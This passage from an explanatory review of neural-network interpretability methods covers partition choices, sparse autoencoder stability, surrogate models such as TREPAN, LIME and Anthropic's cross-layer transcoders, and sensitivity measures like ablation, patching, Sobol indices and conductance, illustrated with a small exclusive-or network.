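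The unstable directions differed from run to run, but as a set they covered much the same region of activation space, so they weren't just noise. The rotated exclusive-or network shows how this is possible, since (h1, h2) and (r1, r2) are different pairs of axes for the same plane. It also shows that the usual matching rule is loose. Directions 45 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so h1 and r1 would narrowly qualify as the same direction, even though removing h1 at (1, 0) lowers the output by 1 and removing r1 lowers it by 1.5.

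Stability depends heavily on the autoencoder's settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of directions were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that standard autoencoders should be unstable, and propose changes that make the list of active directions nearly identifiable. This would remove one source of arbitrariness, but stability is still better evidence about the method than about the network, because a method can give the same wrong answer every time.

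### When two interpretations are equivalent

If different partitions can give different but correct interpretations, it would help to know when two interpretations are equivalent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that they are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Whether the two algorithms for exclusive or are equivalent depends on which partitions researchers allow. If only single neurons can be parts, the algorithms aren't equivalent, because the network with h1 and h2 implements "count and correct" but not "or minus and". If researchers allow any reversible linear map, and the output is a weighted sum of the hidden values, a network that implements one algorithm also implements the other, because (h1, h2) can be converted to (h1 − h2, h2) and back. The paper acknowledges this dependence and notes that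 if researchers allow every map, Sutter and colleagues' result implies that nearly every network implements every interpretation.

Nobody can list all the networks that implement an interpretation, so the paper uses an approximate test called *congruity*, which doesn't require knowing the interpretations. The test starts with two networks and variants of each, made by altering components that don't affect how that network does the task. It then checks whether each network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network, where resemblance means that a linear map can turn one set into the other. The score is near 1 if a network is no closer to its own variants than to the other network, and 0 if it is always closer to its own variants.

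The paper first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six hand-written solutions sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting. With 100 networks for each solution, congruity was high between networks that used the same solution. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and only 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions.

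The test also worked fairly well on real language models. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models complete sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi in one way and Pythia models in another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But two Pythia models each had unexpectedly high congruity with one GPT-2 model, and the paper can't fully explain why. To make the variants, researchers must know which components the task doesn't need, so they still have to divide up the network to some extent.

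### Three answers to the charge of arbitrariness

Critics can object that if researchers choose the parts, an explanation reveals as much about the researchers as about the network. Defenders reply that some partitions are better than others, and usually judge partitions by sparsity, description length or success under intervention.

*Sparsity* favours partitions in which few parts are active at a time. Over the four corners, h1 and h2 are active four times in total, and r1 and r2 six times, so sparsity correctly ranks the neurons above the 45-degree rotation. But it doesn't distinguish (h1, h2) from (h1 − h2, h2), which also has a total of four. The pair (h1 − 2·h2, h2) has a total of only three, yet its first part is just the output, so using it to explain the output only renames the output. Larger studies also suggest that sparsity is an unreliable guide. *Massive Activations Confound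 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a finding from SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, that a better trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction didn't reliably make the directions better at detecting concepts or easier to describe.

*Description length* favours the partition with the shortest full explanation. Gauderis and colleagues divide this length into two parts. The first is the length of the description of the components and their connections, which a computer can measure. The second is the length needed to relate the components to ideas people already have. Dividing a network more finely makes each component simpler but adds connections, and it improves the explanation only if the first part shrinks by at least as much as the second grows. The 45-degree rotation does badly by this standard because its formula for the output is longer and r2 has no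 short name.

This is probably the best account of what people want from a partition, but it still leaves room for choice. The second cost depends on the reader, and nobody has a general way to measure it. Gauderis and colleagues can guarantee that compression makes an explanation more concise only if the code gives shorter descriptions to components that are easier to interpret. To write such a code, researchers would already have to know a good deal about which components people find easy to interpret.

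*Success under intervention* is the hardest of the three to satisfy by accident, if researchers restrict the maps, test them on new inputs and check that the same procedure fails on random networks. It rules out many false explanations of a network but doesn't identify a single true one, since "count and correct" and "or minus and" both score perfectly.

So the charge is partly right, but it applies to some claims more than others. Researchers can find out which claims depend on the partition by repeating the analysis with a second one. At (1, 0), for example, the second part of the hidden layer has no effect if that part is h2, but it does have an effect if that part is r2. Removing the whole layer lowers the output by 1 under either partition.

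## Explaining a network by approximating it with a simpler model

People who don't want to choose a network's parts can leave its internals alone and interpret a surrogate, which is a simpler model fitted to the network's outputs. More recently, researchers have applied the same idea inside language models by replacing some of the layers with approximations that are easier to interpret.

### The case for a readable copy

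A surrogate can be short enough to read in full, which makes it simulatable in Lipton's sense. It gives the reader a single account of everything the network does, rather than separate explanations of individual inputs or neurons. Anyone can check this account by giving both models the same inputs and measuring how much their outputs differ. Fitting a surrogate also requires very little access to the network. Dao and Lee (2020), in *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation*, sort methods by the access they need and conclude that people who can only send inputs to a network over the internet have to approximate it.

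Most ways of fitting a surrogate solve some version of this problem:

minimise E[L(f(x), g(x))] + λ · Ω(g)

Here f is the network and g is a candidate from a class of models that people can read, such as decision trees. L measures how much f and g disagree, for instance by the squared difference between their outputs, and E averages this over a chosen set of inputs. Ω measures how complicated g is, and λ sets how much extra disagreement is acceptable for a simpler model. g is fitted to the network's output, whether or not it is correct. If the network mistakes huskies for wolves, a surrogate with high fidelity does too.

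Over its four corners, the exclusive-or network has an average output of 0.5 whether x1 is on or off, and the same holds for x2. The best linear surrogate therefore has slopes of zero and is the constant 0.5. Its mean squared error is 0.25, which equals the variance of the outputs, so its R² is 0. A decision tree that splits on x1 at 0.5 and then on x2 at 0.5 has four leaves and makes no errors. If Ω counts leaves, the tree is preferred to the constant as long as the penalty for its three extra leaves is less than 0.25, which means that λ is below about 0.083.

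The tree looks much worse if the inputs can be anywhere in the square between the corners, with every point equally likely:

| Surrogate | Mean squared error at the corners | Mean squared error over the square | Largest error in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.5 |
| Constant 0.667 | 0.278 | 0.056 | 0.667 |
| Tree with four leaves | 0 | 0.167 | 1 |
| 1 minus the distance between the sum and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

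The constant 0.667 is the best linear surrogate for the square, and the tree's error there is three times as large. A fidelity score therefore means little without the inputs used to measure it. None of the four surrogates includes h1 or h2.

### Approximation as a definition

Erasmus and colleagues treat approximation as one kind of interpretation among several. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Explain Neural Networks*, make it the definition. An explainable model E is an interpretation of a network f, for a given error δ, if

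|f(x) − E(x)| < δ for every input x.

This is stricter than requiring a low average error, which still allows a few large mistakes. But a close approximation isn't necessarily informative. Over the square, the constant 0.5 is an interpretation for any δ above 0.5, while the tree is one only for δ above 1. The constant is therefore closer by this standard, although it gives no information about how the output depends on the inputs.

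The definition also depends on which models count as explainable. Dong and colleagues require that people can know how each parameter affects the output across all inputs, and they accept any model made of linear pieces, including networks of ReLU neurons. To interpret a network with smooth non-linear functions, they replace each function with a few straight segments. They tried this on a network that classifies small pictures of clothing. The original network was right 88.44% of the time, the version with two segments 86.73%, and the version with five segments 88.51%. These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity. The five-segment version is slightly more accurate than the original, so the two must disagree about some pictures, but we can't tell from these figures how many.

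The bigger problem is that a large network has too many linear regions for anyone to read the result. Dong and colleagues reduce the work by calculating a region's formula only when someone asks about an input in it, but this gives up the single readable account that made surrogates attractive. They justify looking only at outputs by arguing that a network most likely has no intrinsic mechanism to describe. That seems too strong, since "h2 cancels h1 when both inputs are on" describes a mechanism that anyone can test.

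### Growing a tree from a network's answers

Researchers have fitted decision trees to neural networks since at least 1995, when Craven and Shavlik introduced an algorithm called TREPAN. It works as follows:

1. Start with a single leaf that gives the network's most common answer.
2. Choose the leaf where a new question could remove the most disagreement. Many inputs should reach it, and the tree should often be wrong about the network there.
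3. If few training examples reach that leaf, generate new inputs that meet every condition on the path to it, and run the network on them.
4. Find the question that best separates the network's answers, and split the leaf.
5. Repeat until each leaf contains almost only one answer or the tree reaches a size limit.

The third step is the main advantage over learning a tree from data in the usual way. If you start with a thousand examples and each question halves them, only about one is left per leaf after ten questions. But the network can label as many new inputs as the algorithm needs.

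TREPAN's trees can also test whether at least m of n conditions hold. This helps with exclusive or, because testing x1 alone leaves both groups evenly split, so an algorithm that looks only one test ahead finds no gain. Testing whether at least one input is on separates (0, 0) from the rest and cuts the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.167. Testing whether both are on then removes the remaining error. The first test is true exactly when h1 is active, and the second exactly when h2 is. However, TREPAN does not use the hidden layer and would grow the same tree for the network with g1 and g2, so the tree is not evidence of how the hidden layer works.

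Later researchers usually call this approach distillation. The network is the teacher, and the surrogate is a student that learns to reproduce the network's outputs on a chosen set of inputs. The student can learn from the teacher's numerical scores, which distinguish a confident "cat" from a doubtful one. In *YASENN*, Zharov, Korzhenkov and colleagues (2018) recommend using the network's raw scores, because converting them to probabilities loses information.

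Zharov and colleagues' method does use the network's internal activations. It fits one tree to the activations of each layer except the last, and each later tree predicts the errors of the earlier ones. The leaves an input reaches in these trees form a short code for its path through the network. A second simple model describes what inputs with the same code have in common. Zharov and colleagues decided against a single tree for all the activations because it might use only the last layers, which are already close to the answer. For the exclusive-or network, a tree fitted to h1 and h2 could split on whether h2 is active and, if it isn't, on whether h1 is. This tree identifies the right components, but it shows only that their values predict the output.

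The size of these simpler models is a persistent difficulty. Dao and Lee note that trees fitted to deep networks become complex and that long lists of rules are hard to keep track of.

### Fitting a straight line near one input

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, avoids large surrogates by explaining one prediction at a time. It first describes the input in terms of features that people can recognise, such as the words in a review or the patches of a photograph. It then makes many altered versions by removing some of these features at random, and runs the network on each. Versions that resemble the original get more weight. Finally, LIME fits a linear model with only a few terms to the weighted results, and the slopes of that model are the explanation. In symbols, it minimises

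Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over the altered versions z, and π(z) is the weight, which shrinks as z gets further from the original.

Suppose we explain the exclusive-or network's output at (1, 1). Give the original a weight of 1, the two versions with one input switched off a weight of w each, and (0, 0) a weight of w². The best linear fit then has the same slope for both inputs, −(1 − w)/(1 + w):

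| w | Slope for each input | Weighted R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | −0.82 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | −0.98 | 0.98 |

With equal weights, LIME reproduces the useless global fit. As w shrinks, it approaches the correct local statement that switching either input off raises the output by 1, and its fidelity improves. Researchers have proved that gradient methods and LIME share one objective but use different neighbourhoods and losses. Someone has to choose the weights, though, and a user who sees only the slopes can't tell whether −0.33 describes a weak effect or a poor fit. Reporting the R² would help. The altered versions can also be unlike anything the network normally receives, and Slack and colleagues exploited this to hide a discriminatory rule from LIME.

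### When a shallow tree is enough

Whether a small surrogate exists depends on the network and on the questions used to build the surrogate. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study this for binary classifiers in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*. They consider decision trees built from a fixed class H of simple questions. A tree's error is the probability that it disagrees with the classifier on a random input. Its complexity is its depth, which is the largest number of questions used to classify any input.

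They call a classifier *approximable* if, for every distribution of inputs and every ε above zero, some tree has an error of at most ε. It is *interpretable* if the depth needed also stays below some function of ε. This function has to be the same for all distributions, although it may apply only once ε is small enough. One might expect many degrees of interpretability, with depth growing quickly for some classifiers and slowly for others. Bressan and colleagues prove that only three cases are possible:

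- No tree can approximate the classifier to arbitrary accuracy for every distribution.
- Trees can approximate it, but no function of ε limits the depth they need.
- Some fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every ε.

The theorem assumes that H has a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that single questions from H can divide in every possible way. Without this assumption, the fixed depth in the last case becomes one that grows at most logarithmically in 1/ε.

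The exclusive-or network can fall into any of the three cases, depending on what the tree can test. If an output above 0.5 counts as "yes", the "yes" region within the square is a diagonal strip where the sum of the inputs is between 0.5 and 1.5. A tree that can test only x1 fails because it can't distinguish (0, 0) from (0, 1). A tree that can test x1 and x2 separately can approximate the diagonal edges with a staircase, but it needs more and more steps as the inputs get closer to those edges. A tree that can test the sum reproduces the classifier exactly with two tests.

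This supports the previous section's point about partitions, because a good choice of features can make a short explanation possible. But the theorem concerns only whether a tree exists. Bressan and colleagues do not address how much data or computing it would take to find one, and the fixed depth may be enormous. For example, a 28-by-28 greyscale image has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible values. Eight yes-or-no questions identify a pixel's value, so a tree of depth 6,272 can reproduce any classifier of such images. Any such classifier is therefore interpretable in the theorem's sense, although no person could read the tree.

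### Replacing part of a language model

A surrogate can also replace only part of a network. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer contains attention heads and a block of ordinary neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replaced the MLPs of two models with more readable parts and left the attention heads in place. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small research model with 18 layers.

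The readable parts come from a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a block's output from its input. It has a long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained it to minimise

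Σ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + a penalty for active features,

where yₗ is the true output of the MLP in layer l and ŷₗ is the transcoder's version. This has the same form as the general objective, but it compares activations in every layer rather than only final outputs.

Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on average for each token (a word or part of a word). Nobody could read all the features, so people read just those active on a given prompt. With every MLP replaced, the resulting *replacement model* predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of the test prompts. This isn't an estimate for ordinary text, because the test excluded uninteresting tokens by keeping only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

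A *local* replacement model is specific to one prompt, and on that prompt it matches the original model's activations and output exactly. It does this by fixing the attention patterns and scaling factors at the values they had in the original model, and adding an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's.

The error terms guarantee that match, so it is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose we replace the hidden layer of the exclusive-or network with a single feature, a = x1 + x2, and use it as the output. This gives the right output for three of the four inputs, but gives 2 instead of 0 at (1, 1). Adding an error term of −2 there makes the output exactly 0. If we then set x1 to 0 and keep the error term fixed, the copy gives 1 − 2 = −1, while the network gives 1.

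The researchers use the local model to draw an *attribution graph*, in which arrows show how strongly each active feature contributes to others and to the output. They then remove the least influential features, which typically leaves a tenth of the original features and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. In one example, the model completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for the first letter of each word, and from there to the answer.

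Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can't show why the model attends to one word rather than another, which is sometimes the interesting part. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

Other researchers can now use the method on models with public weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs. But in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues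 (2026) report that cross-layer transcoders still have few applications. They suggest that one reason is the computation required, since the number of parameters in the transcoder grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. They also warn that researchers have mostly measured fidelity on small models and short texts, and recommend checking it again for each model and task.

### Is a surrogate either wrong or unnecessary?

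In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the reader usually can't tell which cases those are. If the explanation always agreed with the model, it could replace the model.

Defenders of surrogate models can try to find out where a surrogate is wrong. Zharov and colleagues advise against giving any explanation for inputs where the distillation error is above a chosen threshold, or for inputs whose code is rare. This is sensible, and anyone who can run both models on the input can do it. But it leaves some people without an explanation, and they may be the ones who most need one, because unusual cases are probably harder to imitate.

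Rudin's argument is strongest for people who are choosing which model to use. If a lender finds a four-leaf tree that matches its network on every applicant, it should use the tree. But a lender won't always find one. Dong and colleagues attribute the failures of many surrogates to the large gap in performance between readable models and complicated ones. A refused applicant can't replace the lender's network, but may still learn something from a rough copy of it.

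The argument also assumes that people want explanations in order to predict. The distance formula can replace the exclusive-or network for calculating outputs in the square, but an engineer who wants to know what h1 and h2 do still has to look at the network.

### Copies that fail on new inputs

In practice, a surrogate may match the network on the inputs people tested but fail on others. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) looked for such failures in two-layer transformers. They trained the models to complete strings of nested brackets, such as "([])", with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

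An attention head finds the matching opening bracket by comparing vectors, called keys and queries, for different positions in the string. Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors in the second layer by keeping only the few directions along which they varied most in 1,000 training strings. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so anyone who had studied only the simplified model would have underestimated the original.

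This seems to have happened because the main directions captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth. That was usually enough for familiar strings, but unfamiliar ones needed finer distinctions that the simplification had discarded. Any surrogate that keeps only what accounts for most of the variation in familiar data could have the same problem.

Another simplification would instead have led someone to overestimate the original model. It made the head attend only to the highest-scoring bracket, without spreading some attention over others. The simplified model matched the original in every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the original's accuracy of about 75%.

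The team then trained four-layer models on Java code and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models' predictions agreed with the original models' less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. In the worst case, simplifying a single head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% for Java and as little as 61% for an unfamiliar language. But the team found no noticeable gap for Java code nested more deeply than in training, perhaps because code that people write offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

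So a simplified model may work on one new kind of input and fail on another. Friedman and colleagues think that fitting the surrogate to a wider range of inputs could help in some cases, but could still lose a feature that matters for unfamiliar inputs and accounts for little of the variation. Their models were small, and they changed one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit would have larger effects.

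Replacement models for language models have a similar problem, but their error terms at least make some failures visible. In one example, someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, scrambling the letters and capitals in the request, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes attached to the scrambled words in the attribution graph were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. A decision tree would have produced an answer for an equally strange input with no indication that the answer was unreliable.

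### Matching outputs by a different route

Even a surrogate whose outputs always match the network's may compute them differently, as the distance formula does. Matching activations in every layer rules out more alternatives than matching outputs alone, but not all of them. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder with no error on its training data could still have learned a different function from the original.

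The cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues prefer, increases this risk in one respect. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. In their graphs of a single prompt, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer version. Shorter paths are easier to understand, but if the model really does strengthen the idea of Copenhagen step by step, the shorter graph leaves that out.

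To test how closely the local replacement model matches the original, the researchers changed features in the replacement, made the corresponding changes in the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over the following layers. Larger transcoders reproduced the original's next token more often than smaller ones, but they predicted the size of a change's effects less accurately.

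## Explaining a network by measuring the sensitivity of its components

Ameisen and colleagues had to change the original network and observe the effect to find out how far they could trust their replacement model. Sensitivity analysis uses the same kind of experiment without a replacement model. Researchers change an input or a component of the network and measure the effect.

### No second model to get wrong

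The main argument for this approach is that every number in the explanation comes from the network itself. For example, setting h2 to zero at (1, 1) raises the output to 2, and this result does not depend on the accuracy of a surrogate model.

Sensitivity analysis also explains a network in terms of its own components. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) use this to argue against building a simple linear model alongside a network to find out what its hidden neurons do. The two models may rely on different correlations, so a neuron's influence in the simple model may differ from its influence in the network. Dhamdhere et al. admit that explanations based on the network's own units may be less intuitive.

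There is a strong case for measuring the network directly, but a measurement only establishes the effect of the particular change tested. Researchers still have to choose what to change, what to change it to and which inputs to test, and a different choice can reverse the result.

### From engineering models to hidden neurons

Engineers had this problem long before neural networks were common. A computer model of a river may have so many equations that nobody can tell from reading them how much rainfall affects the output, so engineers vary the rainfall and see how the output changes. *Position Paper* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) traces sensitivity analysis to the statistical design of experiments. It developed in the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers gained access to computers that could run their models, and spread to fields such as nuclear safety and economics. The European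 Union requires it when assessing policies.

A *local* analysis changes one factor and keeps everything else at a single setting. A *global* analysis varies the factors together over their whole range. A method that Max Morris published in 1991 falls between the two. It moves through the space of inputs one factor at a time and averages the resulting changes in the output. It takes little computation, so engineers often use it to find the factors that matter before they run a more accurate method. Critics object that changing one factor at a time leaves large parts of the space unexplored.

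The factor can be any quantity in the system that someone can vary, including an input or a neuron's activation. *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis* (Pomerleau and Touretzky, 1993) applied the idea to hidden neurons. But Scholbeck and colleagues find that machine learning mostly developed without reference to older work on sensitivity analysis, and that its researchers reinvented some of the same tools under other names.

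### What a derivative explains

The simplest measure of sensitivity is the derivative ∂y/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output y changes as input xᵢ changes slightly. Backpropagation calculates it for all inputs at once.

At (0.2, 0.3), the sum of the inputs is 0.5 and only h1 is on. Raising either input a little raises the output by the same amount, so the gradient (the list of derivatives) is (1, 1). At (0.8, 0.7), the sum is 1.5 and both neurons are on, so the gradient is (−1, −1). The output is 0.5 at both points. The derivatives show which way it would move if the inputs changed, but they don't explain why it is 0.5.

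Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, make this point in general. A common version of sensitivity analysis scores each input by its squared derivative:

Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

These scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, not to the output f(x), so they explain a *variation* of the output rather than its value. For a network that detects cars, they show what would make an image more or less of a car, whereas people may want to know what makes it a car. Squaring also removes the sign, so in the exclusive-or network both points get the scores 1 and 1, although the output responds to a change in opposite ways at the two points.

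Explaining a variation suits a refused loan applicant, but a radiologist may want to know what the network found in the scan.

To explain the value, Montavon and colleagues describe an alternative called Taylor decomposition. It picks a reference point x̃ where the output is zero and gives each input the score

Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ).

For (0.8, 0.7), we can take (1, 1) as the reference point. The scores are then 0.2 for x1 and 0.3 for x2, which add up to the output of 0.5. But the output is also zero at (0.8, 1.2), just outside the square, and using that reference point gives scores of 0 and 0.5, which also add up to 0.5. Explaining a value therefore means explaining its difference from the value at a reference point that someone has to choose.

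We can also take derivatives with respect to a network's components. In the exclusive-or network, ∂y/∂h1 is 1 and ∂y/∂h2 is −2 for every input. By this measure, the output is always more sensitive to h2 than to h1, even at (0.2, 0.3), where h2 is off and a slight change to the inputs wouldn't switch it on.

Dimanov and Jamnik (2018) built on such derivatives in *Step-wise Sensitivity Analysis*. Their method starts at the output neuron for one class of image and calculates its derivatives with respect to the neurons one layer below. It keeps the neurons with unusually large derivatives, combining results from many images to describe the network rather than its response to one image. It then repeats the step from each neuron it has kept, producing a dependency graph that links sensitive neurons from layer to layer. Some parts of the graph recurred across ten classes, and Dimanov and Jamnik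 hoped eventually to turn such graphs into decision trees.

In such a graph, a strong link from a neuron to the output doesn't by itself mean that an input affects the output through that neuron. At (0.2, 0.3), the link from h2 to the output would be the strongest, but there would be no link from either input to h2. The effect of x1 through h2 is the product of the derivatives along the path, which is −2 · 0 = 0.

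### Removing or replacing a component

Derivatives describe very small changes and can miss the effect of large ones, as with the function s(x), whose slope hid its dependence on gender. Researchers therefore also make large changes, by holding a component h at some value c and recalculating everything that comes after it. The effect is the resulting fall in the output:

effect = y(x) − y(x; h := c)

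In zero ablation, c is 0. In mean ablation, c is the component's average activation over a set of inputs. In activation patching, c is the component's activation on another input x′, as in an interchange intervention.

For the input (1, 0), h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and the output is 1. Over the four corners, h1 averages 1 and h2 averages 0.25.

| Replacement value | h1 becomes | Output falls by | h2 becomes | Output falls by |
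|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the corners | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Value on (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value on (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Two standard methods, zero ablation and mean ablation, rank the neurons h1 and h2 in opposite orders. With zero ablation, h1 accounts for the whole output and h2 has no effect, while with mean ablation only h2 has an effect.

Both rankings are valid, but they use different baselines. Zero ablation compares each neuron's activation with zero, and h2 is already zero at (1, 0). Mean ablation compares it with the neuron's average activation. At this input, h1 equals its average, while h2 is below its average, which makes the output higher than it would be with h2 at its average. Zero ablation can never detect the effect of a neuron being inactive, because it leaves that neuron unchanged.

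Activation patching makes the comparison explicit. Patching from (0, 1) correctly has no effect, because the hidden layer responds the same way to (0, 1) and (1, 0). In language models, researchers usually patch between two prompts that differ in one controlled way. For the sentence about Juana and Kristi, they might swap the names in the first half and look for components whose activations carry the difference between the prompts. Patching a component that does the same thing on both prompts, such as handling the grammar, has no effect, even if the model couldn't complete the sentence without it.

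The result also depends on which inputs researchers test. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a component can appear responsible for a behaviour on one set of inputs but have a negligible effect on another. Researchers who assemble a circuit from such results must also decide how large an effect must be to include, and a small change to this cut-off can produce a different circuit.

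### Activations the network never produces

In the exclusive-or network, h1 and h2 both depend on the sum of the inputs. As long as that sum isn't negative, h2 is ReLU(h1 − 1), so the network can only produce certain pairs of activations. Setting h1 to zero at (1, 1) creates the pair h1 = 0, h2 = 1, which no input produces. The output is then −2, while the unaltered network's output stays between 0 and 1 everywhere in the square.

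Mean ablation has the same problem. At (1, 0) it combines h1 = 1 with h2 = 0.25, but h2 is only 0.25 when h1 is 1.25. Activation patching can also produce a pair that never occurs, even though the new value did occur on some input. For example, copying h2 from (1, 1) into (1, 0) gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 1. Copying both neurons from the same input would guarantee a normal state, but then we couldn't separate their effects.

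The measurement is defensible for a network whose last step is a weighted sum that anyone can read, because the network does compute −2 from that pair. This defense is less convincing for a large network, because training has adjusted the later layers only to activations that occur in practice. Their response to an impossible combination may have little to do with the component's usual role. A large effect could mean that the network has lost something it needed, or that the replacement disrupted the layers after it.

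Scholbeck and colleagues discuss the same problem for inputs. Engineers can often vary the inputs of a physical model freely, but many regions of a trained model's input space contain few training examples. Some people argue that predictions in those regions still accurately describe the model. Scholbeck and colleagues question the value of an explanation that doesn't reflect anything in the world, and suggest calculating derivatives only where training examples are common. For components, it would probably help to try several replacement values and put more trust in effects that persist across them.

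### Shares of the variance

A global analysis asks how much of the variation in the output comes from each input. It builds on a decomposition of functions that Hoeffding introduced in 1948, and Sobol defined the usual measures in 1990. If the inputs vary independently, the *first-order index* of input xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y),

where E[y | xᵢ] is the average output for a given value of xᵢ. It is the share of the variance that xᵢ accounts for alone. The *total index* is

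Tᵢ = E[Var(y | x₋ᵢ)] / Var(y),

where x₋ᵢ stands for all the other inputs. It is the share that remains, on average, once we know all the others, so it includes the joint effects in which xᵢ takes part.

| Inputs to the exclusive-or network | Variance of the output | First-order index of each input | Total index of each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four corners, equally likely | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Every point in the square, equally likely | 0.056 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

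At the corners, knowing x1 alone doesn't help us predict the output, but once we know x2, the output depends entirely on x1. From the first-order indices alone, we would conclude that neither input matters. The table also shows that the indices depend on the distribution of inputs as well as on the network.

Scholbeck and colleagues cite *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) as an example of using Sobol indices to describe how important regions of an image are. The indices are harder to apply to a network's components because the components' activations depend on each other. If we take h1 and h2 as the network produces them at the corners, h1 determines the output completely and has a first-order index of 1. The index of h2 is 0.33, so the two indices add up to more than 100% of the variance. If we vary h1 and h2 independently,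 with each keeping its own range of values, the indices are 0.4 and 0.6. These add up to 1, but the calculation includes the pair h1 = 0, h2 = 1, which the network cannot produce.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted a measure that takes large changes into account and also divides up the whole output. They started from *integrated gradients*, a method that moves from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x in a straight line and adds up the gradients on the way. The *conductance* of a hidden neuron h is the part of this total that passes through h:

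Cond(h) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) · (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

F is the network's output, and the derivatives are those at the point x′ + α(x − x′). Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that this equals a simpler expression:

Cond(h) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) · (dh/dα) dα

At each small step along the line, one multiplies the change in the neuron's activation by the output's sensitivity to that neuron at that point, then adds up the results. The simpler version runs much faster because it doesn't need a separate calculation for each input.

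Conductance is meant for cases where the derivative is misleading because the output has levelled off. Suppose a network doubles its input and then caps the result at 1, computing min(2x, 1). (The original paper prints max by mistake.) At x = 1, small changes no longer affect the output, so its derivative with respect to the doubled value is zero. But as x increased from 0 to 1, the output rose from 0 to 1 because the doubled value rose, so the doubled value's conductance is 1.

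The conductances of a layer's neurons add up to F(x) − F(x′). If the output is a weighted sum of the layer, each neuron's conductance is its weight times the change in its activation. For the exclusive-or network at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, h1 has a conductance of 2 and h2 has a conductance of −2, which add up to the output difference of 0. Zero ablation gives the same two numbers in this network, but the two methods can disagree when more non-linear steps follow the neuron.

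An earlier measure in *Influence-Directed Explanations* (2018) averages the derivative ∂F/∂h along the line without multiplying by the change in the neuron's activation. At (1, 0), it would give h2 an influence of −2, whereas h2's conductance is 0 because h2 stays at zero all the way from the baseline.

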